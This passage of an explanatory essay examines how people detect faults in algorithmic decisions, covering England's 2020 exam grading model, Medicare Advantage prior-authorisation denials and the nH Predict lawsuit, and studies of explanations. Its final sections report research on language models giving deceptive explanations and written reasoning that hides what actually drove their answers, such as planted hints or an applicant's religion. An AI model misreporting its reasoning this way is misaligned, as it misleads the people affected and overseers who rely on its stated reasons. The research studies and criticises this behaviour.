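Ofqual tested the model on 2019, comparing its predictions with that year's exam results. The model predicted exactly the right grade for 68 per cent of students in history, 61 per cent in maths and 27 per cent in Italian. Weighted by the number of students in each subject, the average was about 61 per cent, so roughly two grades in five were wrong. The model also lowered about two in five of the teachers' grades in 2020, but the similarity is a coincidence. Many of the worst figures come from subjects with small classes, where Ofqual later relied more on teachers.

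Ofqual preferred a more lenient measure, the share of predictions within one grade of the actual grade. That share was above 90 per cent in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. But a student can lose a university place over one grade. The test also assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, so the model probably did worse in 2020.

In its defence, Ofqual notes that exam grades are uncertain too, and that the model matched real results about as often as ordinary markers reach the senior examiner's grade. However, there were no exam scripts in 2020 for anybody to re-mark, as there are in a normal year.

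The complaint about small classes was also justified. The table compares subjects where most schools had few students with subjects where most had many.

| Subject | Schools that kept the teachers' grades | Schools graded on statistics alone | Change in results at A or above since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 69% | 3% | +16.5 points |
| German | 70% | 2% | +13.3 points |
| Maths | 9% | 71% | +0.8 points |
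| Sociology | 11% | 65% | +0.2 points |

Grades rose much more in music than in sociology, and a sudden difference in students' ability is an unlikely explanation. The share of results at A or above rose by 4.7 points at private schools, which often have small classes, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach large groups. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had known about this problem and had found no solution.

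A third complaint, that the model was biased against poorer students, is harder to judge. The adjustment lowered the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest group and 8.3 for the richest. That would be unfair if teachers had been equally generous to both groups, but they may have been more optimistic about poorer students. Ofqual compared the final grades with earlier years and found that the gaps between groups had hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that the model didn't widen the gaps, though a model based on each school's past results will tend to preserve existing ones.

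Complaints about individual grades were much less useful for finding faults, because a student who got a lower grade than she expected could not tell why. Her teachers might have been too generous, or the model might have misjudged her.

### Were the teachers' grades any better?

Because students kept the higher of their two grades, at least 37.7 per cent of results were A or above, a rise of at least 12.5 percentage points in a year. Ofqual couldn't test how accurate the teachers' grades were because it had no grades of the same kind from earlier years.

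Taylor's 1,000 students show that generous grades can be right more often than strict ones, but the teachers' grades in 2020 were probably too generous for that. Compared with 2019, they raised the share of results at A* by 6.2 percentage points, at A or above by 12.5, and at B or above by 13.8. The differences across the whole scale add up to about 52 points, so the average result was about half a grade higher. If the students of 2020 would have done as well as those of 2019, and no teacher was out by more than one grade, then at least 52 per cent of the teachers' grades were too high, whereas the model got about 39 per cent wrong in its test.

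This gives no reason to think the grades people accepted were more accurate than the ones they rejected. It isn't conclusive, because some teachers were surely wrong by two grades, which lowers the minimum, and the test overstated the model's accuracy.

The new grades were unfair in other ways. Teachers differ in how generous they are, and nobody corrected for this any more, so a student with a strict teacher lost out to an equally good student with a lenient one. The next year's applicants had to compete with people who held inflated grades. People had objected to the model because it favoured private schools, but Taylor argues that the teachers' grades favoured them more, even allowing for the model's small-class exception.

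### What protest can correct

Individual appeals could not have dealt with the small-class problem. A sociology student at a large college could not tell from her own grade that music students elsewhere had benefited from the rule. The pattern appears only in the totals, which Ofqual published in its report. Publishing the method did not make people accept it, but it did help them explain their objections, as when an MP at the September hearing cited the small-class rule and the rise in top grades at private schools.

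Protest was also fast. The government gave way in four days, whereas CK was still in court more than five years after her first victory. But protest could not show which grades were wrong, so the government replaced every grade that the model had lowered and left mistakes in students' favour uncorrected.

No official review has established how many grades were wrong. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics in the UK, excluded individual results from its inquiry, according to its *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020). In *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), the OSR warns that a public backlash is now a real risk however "right" an algorithm may be. It also worries, in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, that public bodies will avoid useful models because they fear a backlash.

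Ofqual's model was a fixed formula applied to tables of past results, not AI in the modern sense, and anyone with the data could have followed it in a spreadsheet. But it is hard to justify one person's result from the record of a group, and that is true of any system that predicts what individuals will do, including a bank's credit model. The protests generalize less well, because students all got their results on the same morning, knew others in the same position, and could compare the model's grade with a teacher's. People who are refused a loan get their letters one at a time and seldom have a second opinion to compare.

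## Denied health cover and what appeals reveal

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment usually has a second opinion already, from the doctor who ordered it. More than half of the Americans on Medicare, the government health insurance for older and disabled people, are covered through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all members need *prior authorisation* for some services, which means the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay. Patients and doctors can appeal against a denial, and insurers report the results to the government.

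*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest full set of figures. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials in full or in part.

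KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. But these figures cover only six insurers, which did not have to publish how many appeals they received. The apparent fall in the reversal rate from 81 to 67 per cent may therefore reflect only a difference in the data.

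None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from the rest. KFF notes that a bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of AI.

### From 93 successful appeals to an error rate

The share of denials that are wrong could differ widely from the share of appeals that succeed, because most denials are never appealed. Suppose patients appeal 115 of 1,000 denials and win 93, or about four in five. Assume for now that every appeal reaches the right answer. Then 93 of the denials were wrong and 22 were right, but nobody has checked the other 885. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3 per cent, if all 885 were right, to 97.8 per cent, if all 885 were wrong.

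In general, let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *s* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. Then

share of denials that are wrong = *as* + (1 − *a*)*u* = 0.093 + 0.885*u*.

The share of all denials that are wrong is 81 per cent only if unappealed denials are as likely to be wrong as appealed ones. If they are half as likely, the share is 45 per cent, and if they are a tenth as likely, it is 16 per cent.

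Denials that are appealed could be stronger or weaker cases than those that aren't. Doctors may appeal only when the records clearly support them, which would make the unappealed cases weaker. But the sickest patients may need treatment most and be least able to appeal.

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 per cent, yet more than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded in every year. If people had been appealing only their strongest cases, the success rate should have fallen as more of them appealed. The extra 40 appeals per 1,000 denials seem to have been about as strong as the first 75. This is weak evidence about the 885 denials that nobody appealed, because the extra appeals are a small share of all denials and the mix of treatments may have changed.

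Figures for care after a hospital stay show how misleading the success rate can be. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests*, covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. The table takes its figures for all three types of facility from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) and adds the range calculated from the formula.

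| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The ranges for the share of denials that were wrong overlap almost completely for nursing facilities and long-term care hospitals. A larger share of the hospital denials may therefore have been wrong, even though the nursing facility denials look far worse when judged by successful appeals alone.

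### Why a successful appeal may not mean a mistake

Even the 9 per cent minimum depends on appeals reaching the right answer. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a required document. Suppose a hospital forgets to send the physical therapist's notes. The insurer's reviewer sees no evidence that the patient needs more care, refuses cover, and reverses the decision when the notes arrive. The denial was wrong about the patient, but it resulted from the missing notes, and a better algorithm or a more careful reviewer might not have prevented it. If a third of the 93 successful appeals were like this, the insurers' own mistakes would account for only 62, or about 6 per cent of denials.

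Insurers may also give in for strategic reasons. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF suggests that an insurer may prefer to pay because losing at that stage counts against the plan's star rating, a public quality score. KFF also reports a more flattering explanation from the inspector general, that the prospect of independent review makes insurers examine appeals more carefully.

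In the 2025 figures, large insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but only 47 per cent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 per cent in the plans sold on HealthCare.gov, where no automatic outside review follows. Insurers in Medicare Advantage may be giving in to protect their ratings, in which case some of their original denials were justified. Or they may be reviewing appeals more carefully, in which case insurers in the other two markets are probably leaving mistakes uncorrected.

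An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that a denial was right either, since the second reviewer can make the same mistake as the first. Unless we place some trust in the appeals process, the appeal figures are compatible with any error rate from zero to 100 per cent.

### nH Predict and the "90% error rate"

The best-known claim about algorithms in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, and several living patients later joined the case. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes how the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts how long she will need care and when she should be discharged.

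The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement. They say managers set targets to keep nursing stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who missed them. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides what it covers. A company spokesperson quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the program a guide to the help a patient may need, and said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

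On its second page, the complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate". The basis, given much later, is an allegation that insurers or judges reverse more than 90 per cent of appealed denials. The figure is therefore the success rate of appeals. Potter (2026) wrote *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* because people were sharing the 90 per cent claim as breaking news almost three years after the lawsuit began.

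The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a KFF study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. A later edition of the study, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, covers only claims for treatment patients have already had and leaves out prior authorisation.

The plaintiffs cite the low number of appeals to show that UnitedHealth can get away with wrongful denials. That is a reasonable argument, but having so few appeals also makes their success rate weak evidence of how often denials are wrong. If patients appealed 2 denials in every 1,000 and won 90 per cent of the time, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

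Another problem with calling this the model's error rate is that a model that predicts how much care people need also makes predictions for patients the insurer approves. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14 per cent of requests for nursing facilities. If every denial was wrong and every approval was right, naviHealth would still have decided 86 per cent of requests correctly.

The inspector general found that naviHealth processed half of all requests for nursing facilities, and that insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials when patients appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed denials. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials at the average rate of 18 per cent, and the appeals were decided correctly, at least one in six of its denials was wrong.

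It is unclear how much of this is due to the algorithm. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026), a ruling on what UnitedHealth must disclose, cites a Senate investigation into the company's denials. The investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced both together, this finding can't show which of them caused the increase.

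There is also some evidence that naviHealth is strict even when it does not use nH Predict. A naviHealth witness stated that the company does not use the program for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. Becker's reports that naviHealth denied 68 per cent of requests for rehabilitation facilities and 73 per cent for long-term hospitals, higher rates than those of other contractors or of insurers that processed requests themselves. If the witness is right, nH Predict does not explain those denials.

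The lawsuit has not settled the question. The court dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The March order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs will not be able to run their own cases through it.

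In August 2026, UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs were still arguing about a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026).

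### Who doesn't appeal

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relies on patients being too ill, too poor or too badly informed to appeal. They offer no data on this, but their own stories show how each obstacle could stop someone from appealing.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy. His family appealed and lost, then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Someone who stays in a facility during an appeal has to pay for the extra days if the appeal fails, and McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that this risk discourages people from appealing.

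Having help also makes a difference. Darlene Buckner had just had open-heart surgery when UnitedHealth refused her a place in a rehabilitation or nursing facility. A hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day. When UnitedHealth refused Frank Perry a place in a rehabilitation facility, his wife, a physician, phoned the company and got it to agree. A patient without such help would have had to challenge the refusal alone, soon after leaving hospital.

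Expecting a denial can stop a patient from asking for cover. Glennette Kell won her first appeal, but UnitedHealth had sent another denial the day before. She lost the next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. After a later operation, her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again, but she went home without care because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse. Even a perfect study of denials would leave out cases like this, because a patient who never asks has no denial or appeal to count.

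The totals also suggest that people appeal more when more money is at stake. The average stay costs traditional Medicare $16,000 in a nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, and the share of denials that people appealed rose in the same order, from 18 to 31 to 36 per cent. Appeal rates also vary by insurer. In 2024, members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6 per cent of denials, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9 per cent. Differences in how timid members are seem unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may have less reason to fight its decisions.

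Earlier research cited by KFF found that a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding specific terms their insurer used. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth refuses to show patients their nH Predict reports on the grounds that the information is proprietary. Dun & Bradstreet similarly told CK that its method was a trade secret.

The national appeal figures can't show whether people with less money or education, or the oldest patients, give up more often, because insurers report only totals for each contract. A 2024 rule would have required Medicare Advantage insurers to study how prior authorisation affects people with certain social disadvantages, but according to KFF, the Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The study could have shown whether insurers deny disadvantaged people more often, though figures on appeals would also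 have been needed to show who gives up.

### People who win seldom look for faults

Appeals come only from people who lost something. To learn whether people who got what they wanted would notice a fault, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) ran an online experiment on how fair people think an algorithm is. The algorithm decided which workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, received a special qualification. The researchers varied whether the result favoured the participant and whether they described the algorithm as strongly biased against particular groups.

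Participants rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and the size of this effect depended partly on their education and gender. Telling them about the algorithm's bias, which most people would never hear about, lowered the ratings, but the decision they received had a larger effect.

A 2025 experiment by Esch and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Winners rated the procedure as fairer than losers did, even when it was identical. This evidence is less direct than Wang, Harper and Zhu's because the procedure had no known bias for participants to weigh against their own result. Both experiments used ratings of minor decisions, and someone whose mother needs a nursing home might care much more about a bias that could affect her next time.

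If patients judge insurers in the same way, a satisfaction survey would be nearly useless for finding wrongful denials. Suppose nine in ten patients are satisfied when their request is approved, but only two in ten when it is denied. With a denial rate of 7.7 per cent, about 85 per cent of all patients would be satisfied, whether all the denials were right or all were wrong.

### Which faults lead to complaints

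People find a mistake most easily when they can compare the decision with something they know. UnitedHealth wrote to Lokken that he needed minimal help with washing and grooming, but his therapist had recorded weakness and paralysis in his notes. His family and his doctor saw the conflict straight away. They still lost, because people who notice a mistake also have to convince somebody who can correct it.

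Large numbers of complaints can also point to problems, even though they don't give an error rate. When insurers reverse 95 per cent of appealed denials for one kind of care, something is probably going wrong at the first stage, whether in the reviews or in the paperwork. Based on these figures, HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare look for breakdowns in the first reviews and find out why some insurers and contractors deny so much more than others.

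Bias against a group is much harder to find through complaints. Insurers and their contractors denied 40 per cent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of requests from everyone else. Some of this gap may be justified, since residents already have some care where they live. But a resident who is denied care can't know that people in her position get refusals almost four times as often. Even if she appeals and gets her place, the pattern continues for other residents.

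A fault that affects everyone equally can be harder still to notice. Suppose a program gives every patient with a broken hip two-thirds of the days of care they need. Patients who compare their decisions will find they all got the same number of days, which makes the decision look fair. A second reviewer who uses the same standard will uphold it. Regulators are better placed than patients to correct such a standard. Since the 2024 plan year, a federal rule has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorisation to cover less than traditional Medicare would.

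Patients have the least reason to report wrongful approvals, although unnecessary treatment can harm them. Whoever pays for the treatment may complain instead. In October, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reported that six employers were suing the insurer over claims it had allegedly approved improperly. These employers use UnitedHealth to run their health plans but pay their staff's medical bills themselves, so they bear the cost of every wrongful approval.

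Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024. If 1 per cent of those approvals were wrong, insurers would have made 487,000 mistakes, more than the roughly 380,000 denials that patients got reversed. None would appear in the appeal figures, because patients have no reason to appeal an approval. An insurer would find them only by re-examining a random sample of its decisions, including approvals.

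## A discriminatory exam model that people found fair

A patient who sees only her own denial can hardly tell that an insurer treats people like her worse than others. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), participants had a better chance of noticing discrimination because each saw eight decisions by the same system. The system predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers normally must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass.

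The researchers took the idea from models used to set school grades, as in England in 2020. They used records of 20,000 candidates who sat the bar exam between 1991 and 1997. The records included much better predictors of passing, such as university grades and class rank, but the model used only race and gender.

### Why 93.7 per cent is a poor score

Two of the three groups of participants saw accuracy figures showing that the model was right 93.7 per cent of the time. A rule that predicted a pass for every candidate would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time, because nearly everyone in the data passed.

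The two rules disagree only about Black men. The discriminatory model is right about the Black men who failed and wrong about those who passed. In every 1,000 candidates, it gets 937 right and the simple rule gets 948 right, so 11 more Black men passed than failed. If 25 of the 1,000 are Black men, then 18 of them passed and 7 failed. The model makes 63 mistakes, which are those 18 men and 45 other candidates who failed.

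More than half of the Black men the model marked as failing had in fact passed, whatever the true number of Black men in the data. These errors barely affect the overall score because the group is so small.

### What 83 people made of it

Participants judged whether each of the eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a line saying that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. One group of 28 saw nothing more. A second group of 27 also saw the accuracy figures. A third group of 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The information was accurate, but none of the additions showed what the model based its predictions on.

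| Measure | Most information | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (other two groups together) |
| Trust in the model | 25.3 | 16.8 (least information) |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (other two groups together) |
| "Fair across races", from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.9 (least information) |

Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly worked out what the model used, for example by naming race together with family income, and nobody identified the rule. Participants called the model fair in 19 comments, and one wrote that it had "no racial or gender bias".

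A law student did object that test scores, grades and class rank can't determine whether someone will pass, writing, "A person is not just their data." That would be a sensible complaint about a model that used grades, but this one ignored them. The designers might have satisfied the student by adding more facts about each candidate's studies, without changing the rule.

Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The results for agreement and satisfaction are unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence on fairness is weaker. Of the ratings for race, gender, bias in general and ethics, only the rating for race differed significantly between the groups. An average of 4.8 is also only a little above the midpoint of the scale, so people found the model only slightly fair. The third group got both charts and similar candidates, so it is unclear which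 of the two made the difference.

Participants were also judging strangers. If the model failed a Black man with excellent grades, he would know his own record and have far more reason to look for the cause than they did. If he could edit his profile and run the model again, he would find it quickly, because changing either his race or his gender would change the result to a pass. A white woman would have to change both to see a fail, and having passed, she would have no reason to try.

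### A reason with nothing in it

The charts in the bar exam study at least contained information. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether a reason can work with no information in it at all. (This is the psychologist Ellen Langer, who has no connection with the home loan letters.)

At a university in New York, experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, told others they were in a rush, and told the rest "because I have to make copies", which would apply to anyone using the machine. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

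| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree to small requests out of habit when they hear a "because", but think about the reason when the request is larger.

This is one of the best-known results in psychology, but it depends on five people at a copier. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that the empty reason raised agreement to small favours by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14, which is barely statistically significant. For small and large favours together, it raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 per cent, with a standard error almost as large as the gain. The evidence for the other half of the theory is no stronger, because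 the advantage of a real reason for large favours was not statistically significant.

In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes repeated the experiment with some changes in two studies, with 42 and 96 people, and did not get the same result in either. People did pay attention to what the experimenter said. In another of her studies, people agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick". Langer and colleagues replied that people are mindful only some of the time. Later books and articles make the much stronger claim that almost any reason will do.

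Tests of empty explanations for AI systems have also had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several. In one, an empty explanation changed people's trust in a system that recommends healthy choices as much as a real one did. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier far more often when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none. In a third, empty explanations made people less uncertain and more trusting, but only when they seemed to come from a human. In a fourth, they made people less likely to suspect a moderator of bias, but only when the moderator was human. The German refusal letters loosely fit these last two results, since the empty reason helped the official somewhat more than the computer.

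Under Langer's theory, an empty reason should fail when someone is refused a loan or a daycare place, because more is at stake than in letting someone copy five pages. An empty reason partly worked in the German experiment, but the participants didn't need the daycare place themselves.

### Four ways to satisfy without informing

A bank that wants a refused applicant to go away content has other means besides an empty reason. It can give her accurate detail that has nothing to do with the decision, as in the bar exam study. It can choose among the true reasons, or it can give a false one. (It can also simply let her talk, as with the students who felt better after commenting on a target that was already fixed.)

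The table applies all four to the woman in the home loan example, who has been in her job for six years, but whose file lists three.

| Kind of explanation | What the bank might write | What would expose it | Could she do this alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | "You did not meet our criteria." | Asking whether the bank could send the same sentence to anyone it refuses | Yes |
| True but irrelevant detail | "Our system learned from 20,000 loans. This chart compares your loan with others." | Changing one fact at a time to see which ones change the decision | Only if the bank lets her test the system |
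| True but selective reason | "Your income is too low." | Her full file and everything that counted, or other people's results if the fault affects a group | Sometimes for an error in her own file, but not for a pattern across a group |
| False reason | "You moved house recently." | Her own records if she has not moved, or a test of the system if she has | Only if the false part is about her own life |

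If she recognizes that the bank's reason is empty, she has good grounds to ask again, but she still doesn't know about the wrong entry in her file.

Irrelevant detail is harder to dismiss, because people would have to know the rule to see that the detail has no bearing on it. More irrelevant detail can also make people feel that they have heard enough. In the bar exam study, eight of the 28 people with the least information said that something important was missing. Fewer people said so in the other two groups, which had more information, even though all three groups knew equally little about how the model decided.

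Selective reasons are the hardest of the four to object to, because every bank has to select. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a decision almost always has many possible explanations, and that an explanation short enough to understand has to leave something out. A bank can choose the most convenient one without writing anything untrue, so checking whether each statement is correct doesn't help the applicant. She needs to know what the bank left out, and even a full copy of her file would not reveal a pattern across many applicants.

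A stated reason can be false because the fact it cites is false or because the model did not use that fact. If the letter cites a move she never made, she will notice at once. If she did move but the model gave her address no weight, every fact in the letter will match her memory, and only someone who can run the model with a different address will find out that the reason is false.

Any of these can happen without bad intentions, since a designer may add charts because customers like them. But developers can also build explanations to hide the rule in use, which is fairwashing in the full sense. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), such explanations led experts to trust a model that experts found untrustworthy when they saw how it worked. Whether the bank meant to mislead her makes little difference to the applicant, because she would need the same evidence either way to find out that she was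 misled.

### Explanations that language models write

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write a plausible reason for a wrong decision in seconds, a task that used to take some effort. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their ratings. When the system called a false headline true, belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points on a five-point scale. Adding a made-up explanation raised belief by a further 0.32 points.

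Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who said they knew about the subject were no harder to mislead, and they were slightly easier to persuade when the headlines were false.

The explanations came from GPT-3, which is long out of date, and the researchers picked out the better ones. At least one trivia item also seems to be mislabeled. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but the box is bright orange. The figures above come from the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

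Judging headlines takes general knowledge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) instead used questions that people could not easily check, which put participants closer to the position of a refused applicant. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

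| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

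Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them. But in their data, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, so people who saw it judged slightly better overall than people who saw nothing. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points is no more than one standard error. The study therefore can't establish that one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, or that arguments on both sides made them accept fewer.

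More worryingly, participants in the same study said that 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5 per cent of the model's own written reasoning. A second model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards and had played no part in working out the answers.

Refusal letters are normally one-sided too. A bank could include the best argument against its decision along with the reasons for it, but it might prefer not to, because that would help the applicant start an appeal.

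### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

A language model that makes a decision can also write out its reasoning. Many systems do this before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. If that text faithfully recorded how the model decided, a refused applicant could ask to read it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. In the most common test, researchers add a suggested answer to a question. If the model switches to that answer, the suggestion must have influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the suggestion only about 25 and 39 per cent of the time, respectively. In one case, a model given a trigonometry problem with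 the hint that the answer was 4 wrote out several steps that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. That is more reassuring for a long proof than for a loan application, which a model could probably accept or refuse without writing anything down.

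In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of decision by having seven language models judge applications for loans, job interviews and university places. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as gender, religion or how formally the applicant wrote, and looked for differences that changed the decision but rarely appeared in the stated reasons.

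Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It explained the refusal by describing the applicant's debts as too high for the income, but in the approval it described the same debts as acceptable because the applicant was otherwise creditworthy. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the answers where the decision changed.

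The unmentioned effects of race and gender all favoured women and minorities, contrary to what most people would expect. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other features of the applications may partly explain this. Whichever group such an effect favours, an applicant it disadvantages gets a letter that mentions debts but not race or gender.

The letter may even be true, since the debts could have counted too. She could check every figure in it and find nothing wrong. If the bank let her change her religion on the form and try again, she would probably still learn little, because the effect amounts to a net 37 decisions in 1,000 and most applicants would get the same answer. A changed answer would not prove much either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input. The researchers needed hundreds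 or thousands of pairs to separate these effects from chance.

Someone with access to the model can do much better. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for surprising behaviour in ordinary use, change one thing in the input, and run the model 30 times on each version. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 runs. The mistake occurred only once in 30 runs after they replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", so the original names had misled the model. A full investigation involved 5 to 15 such changes and cost one or two dollars.

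At that price a bank could investigate every refusal that an applicant disputes. The applicant can't do it herself, because she has neither the model nor the instructions the bank gave it. Examining the model's internal activity hasn't yet made such investigations easier. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools for this, and none helped an AI system predict which changes to the input would matter.

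### Evidence in favour of stated reasons

The reasons that models give for their own answers aren't worthless. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 language models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then had to predict what the first model would answer for a similar patient. If *A* is their accuracy without the explanation and *B* their accuracy with it, the measure is

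gain = (*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*),

or the share of wrong predictions that the explanation put right. It came to between 11 and 37 per cent. If an observer gets 70 predictions in 100 right without the explanation, a gain of 30 per cent brings that to 79.

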